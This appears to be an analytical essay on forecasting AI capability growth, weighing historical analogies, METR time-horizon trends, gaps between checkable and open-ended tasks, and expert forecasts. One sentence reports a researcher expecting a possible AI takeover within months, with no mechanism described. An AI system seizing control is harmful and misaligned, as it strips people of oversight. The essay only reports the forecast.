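Erik Larson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines lack abduction, which is inference from a surprising fact to a plausible explanation. Someone who sees a wet street may guess that it rained or, if the next street is dry, that a water main burst. Deduction cannot produce either guess, since the wet street doesn't imply either cause. Larson thinks that machine learning, which he considers a form of induction, cannot produce them either, and that nobody knows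 how to program abduction. He leaves open whether machines could ever think like people. The "myth" of his title is that they inevitably will.

### Engines, maize and gold

The history of technology has clear exceptions to the first premise. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of the limits of heat engines in 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850.

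Newcomen did understand part of how his engine worked. Earlier experimenters had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses, which together explain why the piston goes down. But he didn't know how much work a given amount of coal could do, and he discovered one of the engine's main features, the spray of cold water into the cylinder, by luck. According to Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who built such engines, cold water leaked in through a flaw and condensed the steam so fast that the piston came down and broke the machine.

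Breeders knew even less about their process. In 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, the University of Illinois started selecting maize for oil. The experimenters planted seed from the oiliest ears every year, and after about a hundred generations the kernels' oil content had risen from about 5 per cent to around 20 per cent, far above that of any ear in the original field. Breeding is a closer parallel to AI than the steam engine is, because training also changes a system step by step according to a measured result, while the people in charge understand little of what is changing inside.

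Alchemists worked patiently and imaginatively for centuries but failed to turn other metals into gold. The goal was physically possible, and in the twentieth century physicists made tiny amounts of gold from mercury and from bismuth. Hotter furnaces would not have helped the alchemists, because a furnace only rearranges electrons. Making gold from another element requires changing the nucleus, which takes roughly a million times as much energy per atom.

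No process can produce perpetual motion. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines in 1775, decades before physicists established the conservation of energy. The academicians were right, though they had a long record of failures to go on and no complete theory.

The successful cases differ from the failures in that early attempts partly achieved the actual goal. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all the energy in its coal, but it pumped water, and mine owners could see each later improvement in their coal bills. Alchemists produced yellow alloys that looked like gold but failed an assay, and making an alloy yellower brought them no closer to making gold.

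This is a problem for the sceptic's argument. If "knowing a process" means being able to explain how it actually works, the steam engine and maize are counterexamples to the first premise. If it means having a process with a record of partial success, the first premise is much more plausible, but the second becomes doubtful, because AI developers may already have such a process.

Whether they do depends on whether present abilities are real, like the power of Newcomen's engine, or only look real, like yellow brass that passes for gold. In mathematics they are real, since a proof that passes a proof checker is valid however the system found it. It is harder to tell whether an essay or a business plan that reads well shows good judgement, because there is no quick test for that.

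### Extending a trend

The opposite inference is that a steady trend will continue, even if no one knows what drives it. People usually cite a chart of AI models' "time horizons". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who post the chart often do so to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce.

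METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long a human expert takes over each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI agent attempt them, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people 6.75 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks in human time. It isn't the time that the agent spends working.

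*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in 2025, was about seven months, which would put that point in mid-2030. After three years, the two rates give horizons that differ by a factor of about 30. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty grows so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

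The speed of the trend is more robust than the individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including on tasks where some human attempts failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present rate of doubling that would shift a forecast by only a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger human testers, the doubling time could be wrong.

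Single estimates can be very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, equivalent to more than a year of progress. The units are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

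This matters mainly because there is no agreed mechanism behind the trend. Horizons rose while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, and they kept rising after the loss began to fall steeply, so the trend has several causes whose relative contributions change. Some of these causes, such as the growth in spending, cannot last.

From 1811, Cornish mining engineers published regular figures for the work their steam engines did with a bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled by the 1840s and then stopped rising. Anyone who extended the trend in 1825 would have predicted well for more than a decade. Carnot's theory would have given them an upper limit: no engine can turn more than 1 − (T_cold / T_hot) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, that is 26 per cent. But the engines levelled off far below this limit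 for practical reasons, so even a correct theory of it would not have let anyone predict when the improvement would end. AI developers have not worked out either the theoretical limit on their systems or the practical reasons that improvement might stop short of it.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks can also be scored by a program, and training improves that kind of work most. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress on tasks without clear answers may not have sped up as much.

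METR did include some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

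In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with real work, using figures that AI companies published about their own research. After he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but his more important claim is that the length of real tasks agents can complete is growing much more slowly than the trend.

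OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to just those two ranges, puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

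Two ranges are far too few for a reliable fit, and researchers may give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some progress. Still, the calculation suggests how METR and Naam could both be right. Agents may have become much better at long tasks, which they still complete only some of the time, without becoming much more dependable on short ones. One success in many attempts is enough for a proof or a scientific discovery, but running a hospital or a company requires dependability.

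### How claims of a missing ingredient have fared

Deutsch and Larson each name something they think machines lack, and earlier claims like theirs can be checked against what machines later did. Larson's book discusses Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, the program must work out who "they" are. Answering seems to require the everyday guesswork that Larson calls abduction. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 per cent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent.

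ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which agents did better in teams, is a harder and more recent case. It requires a player to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Its designers at the ARC Prize Foundation thought current AI lacked these abilities. When they released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best models scored under 1 per cent.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, where Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

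The standard scores alone show that the missing ability came within reach in less than a year. The gap of nearly 30 points is harder to interpret. The setup around a model is part of the system, so the higher score is a real achievement of the system as a whole. But if people have to adapt the setup for each new kind of problem, they are supplying some of the generality themselves. A fairer test of the model's generality would let it build its own setup for games its developers have never seen.

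Deutsch's claim is harder to test. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. A model that produces thousands of attempted proofs for a checker to reject does something quite similar. The checker needs no mathematical creativity, so in mathematics Deutsch was wrong that the judge must have the ability it is judging. His objection still applies where no such checker exists, which is the evaluation problem again.

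People who doubt AI's generality now tend to point to its weakness on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models. ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason not to treat the first result as permanent.

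Past failures of claims that AI lacks some necessary ingredient give only moderate support to the idea that nothing is missing. Most of the claims that failed came with a test, which gave developers a target, and a system can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to detect. A sceptic can also point out that "every missing ingredient so far has turned up" is itself a trend that no known mechanism explains.

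### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Even if present methods stopped short of superintelligence, other methods might reach it. A change of method is the hardest to forecast of the four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it, as Popper also argued.

People can forecast roughly how often new methods arrive. Suppose that AI has had four major changes since 2012: deep networks trained on graphics processors, the transformer, large-scale pretraining, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. That is one every three and a half years. If major changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is about 76 per cent. The list depends on judgement, though, and people chose its entries because they worked. The calculation also doesn't show what the next method would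 do.

Major breakthroughs may matter less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gains to many small changes, and only a minority to breakthroughs like the transformer. Progress through small changes is easier to extrapolate, but less likely to supply an ingredient that is missing altogether.

The possibility of unknown methods is a reason not to rule superintelligence out, but it gives little support for expecting it by any particular date. The same appeal could support almost any prediction. Someone could have used it to defend alchemy, and nuclear physics did eventually provide a way to make gold, but it came centuries later and cost far more than the gold was worth. AI systems that do research might find new methods faster, which would make past rates of discovery a less reliable guide.

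### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century.

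Anthropic's survey report *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults.

These results conflict less than they appear to. A system could make one great discovery, in a field where it can check its ideas, and still be worse at the job than a good nurse manager or diplomat. The panel's milestone also falls short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. Anyone who accepts the panel's dates should therefore expect superintelligence later, unless the first system to reach the milestone improves very quickly.

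Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about whether progress will continue. Employees see unreleased models and know what is being developed. They also have a financial interest in the company, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work there. The panel was more independent, but it answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which have probably changed at least one panelist's predicted date.

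Some forecasters expect superintelligence much sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of it in 2027, though he puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year at under 50 per cent. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Many of these forecasters were reacting to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Their forecasts therefore depend on the research loop continuing to strengthen, but estimates of its returns are uncertain enough to allow either acceleration or a slowdown.

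Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly and take its automation of AI research seriously, but they disagree about what follows. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. A system might find a promising drug in a day, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone finds a faster way to test drugs safely. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in this sense.

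That is a forecast about society, and it could be right even if superintelligent systems existed. It bears on whether such systems will exist, but only where the same bottlenecks delay AI research itself, for example when testing a new idea requires a slow and expensive training run.

Further superhuman results seem very likely in mathematics, programming and other fields where work can be checked quickly, because a process that produces them is already running and its main conditions are known. AI is also improving at work that nobody can check quickly, but no comparable process exists there. Little evidence supports a confident date for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. A confident prediction that it is decades away would be just as hard to justify, given how much has changed since March.

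### Observations that would tell the mechanisms apart

Forecasts would improve if people knew which mechanism was doing most of the work. Each proposed mechanism implies something that developers could look for:

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | An old and a new pretrained model stay far apart after identical post-training, on all kinds of work | The old model nearly catches up |
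| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Gains are largest where a program can check the work, and spread only partly to other fields | Uncheckable work improves just as fast, with no new way to judge it |
| AI improving AI | With the same chips and staff, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last | Doublings take longer even as AI does more of the research |
| Groups of AI systems | For the same total number of tokens, larger communicating groups solve problems that separate agents do not | Separate agents do as well |
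| A new method | Ability jumps at a fixed amount of computing power, and rivals who copy the method get the same jump | Gains come from many small changes |

Present evidence fits the prediction about checked answers fairly well. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. But a program can test much of that code, so being able to check the work cannot fully explain the difference.

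The prediction about AI improving AI is the most important one for anyone who fears or hopes for an intelligence explosion. It is difficult to test because companies keep adding chips and money. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributed that acceleration mostly to AI. A developer could help settle the question by giving one research team a fixed supply of chips for a year and measuring how quickly its training methods improved.

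Publishing more internal data would help less than one might hope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic had changed its models, tools and spending at the same time, which made their effects hard to separate.
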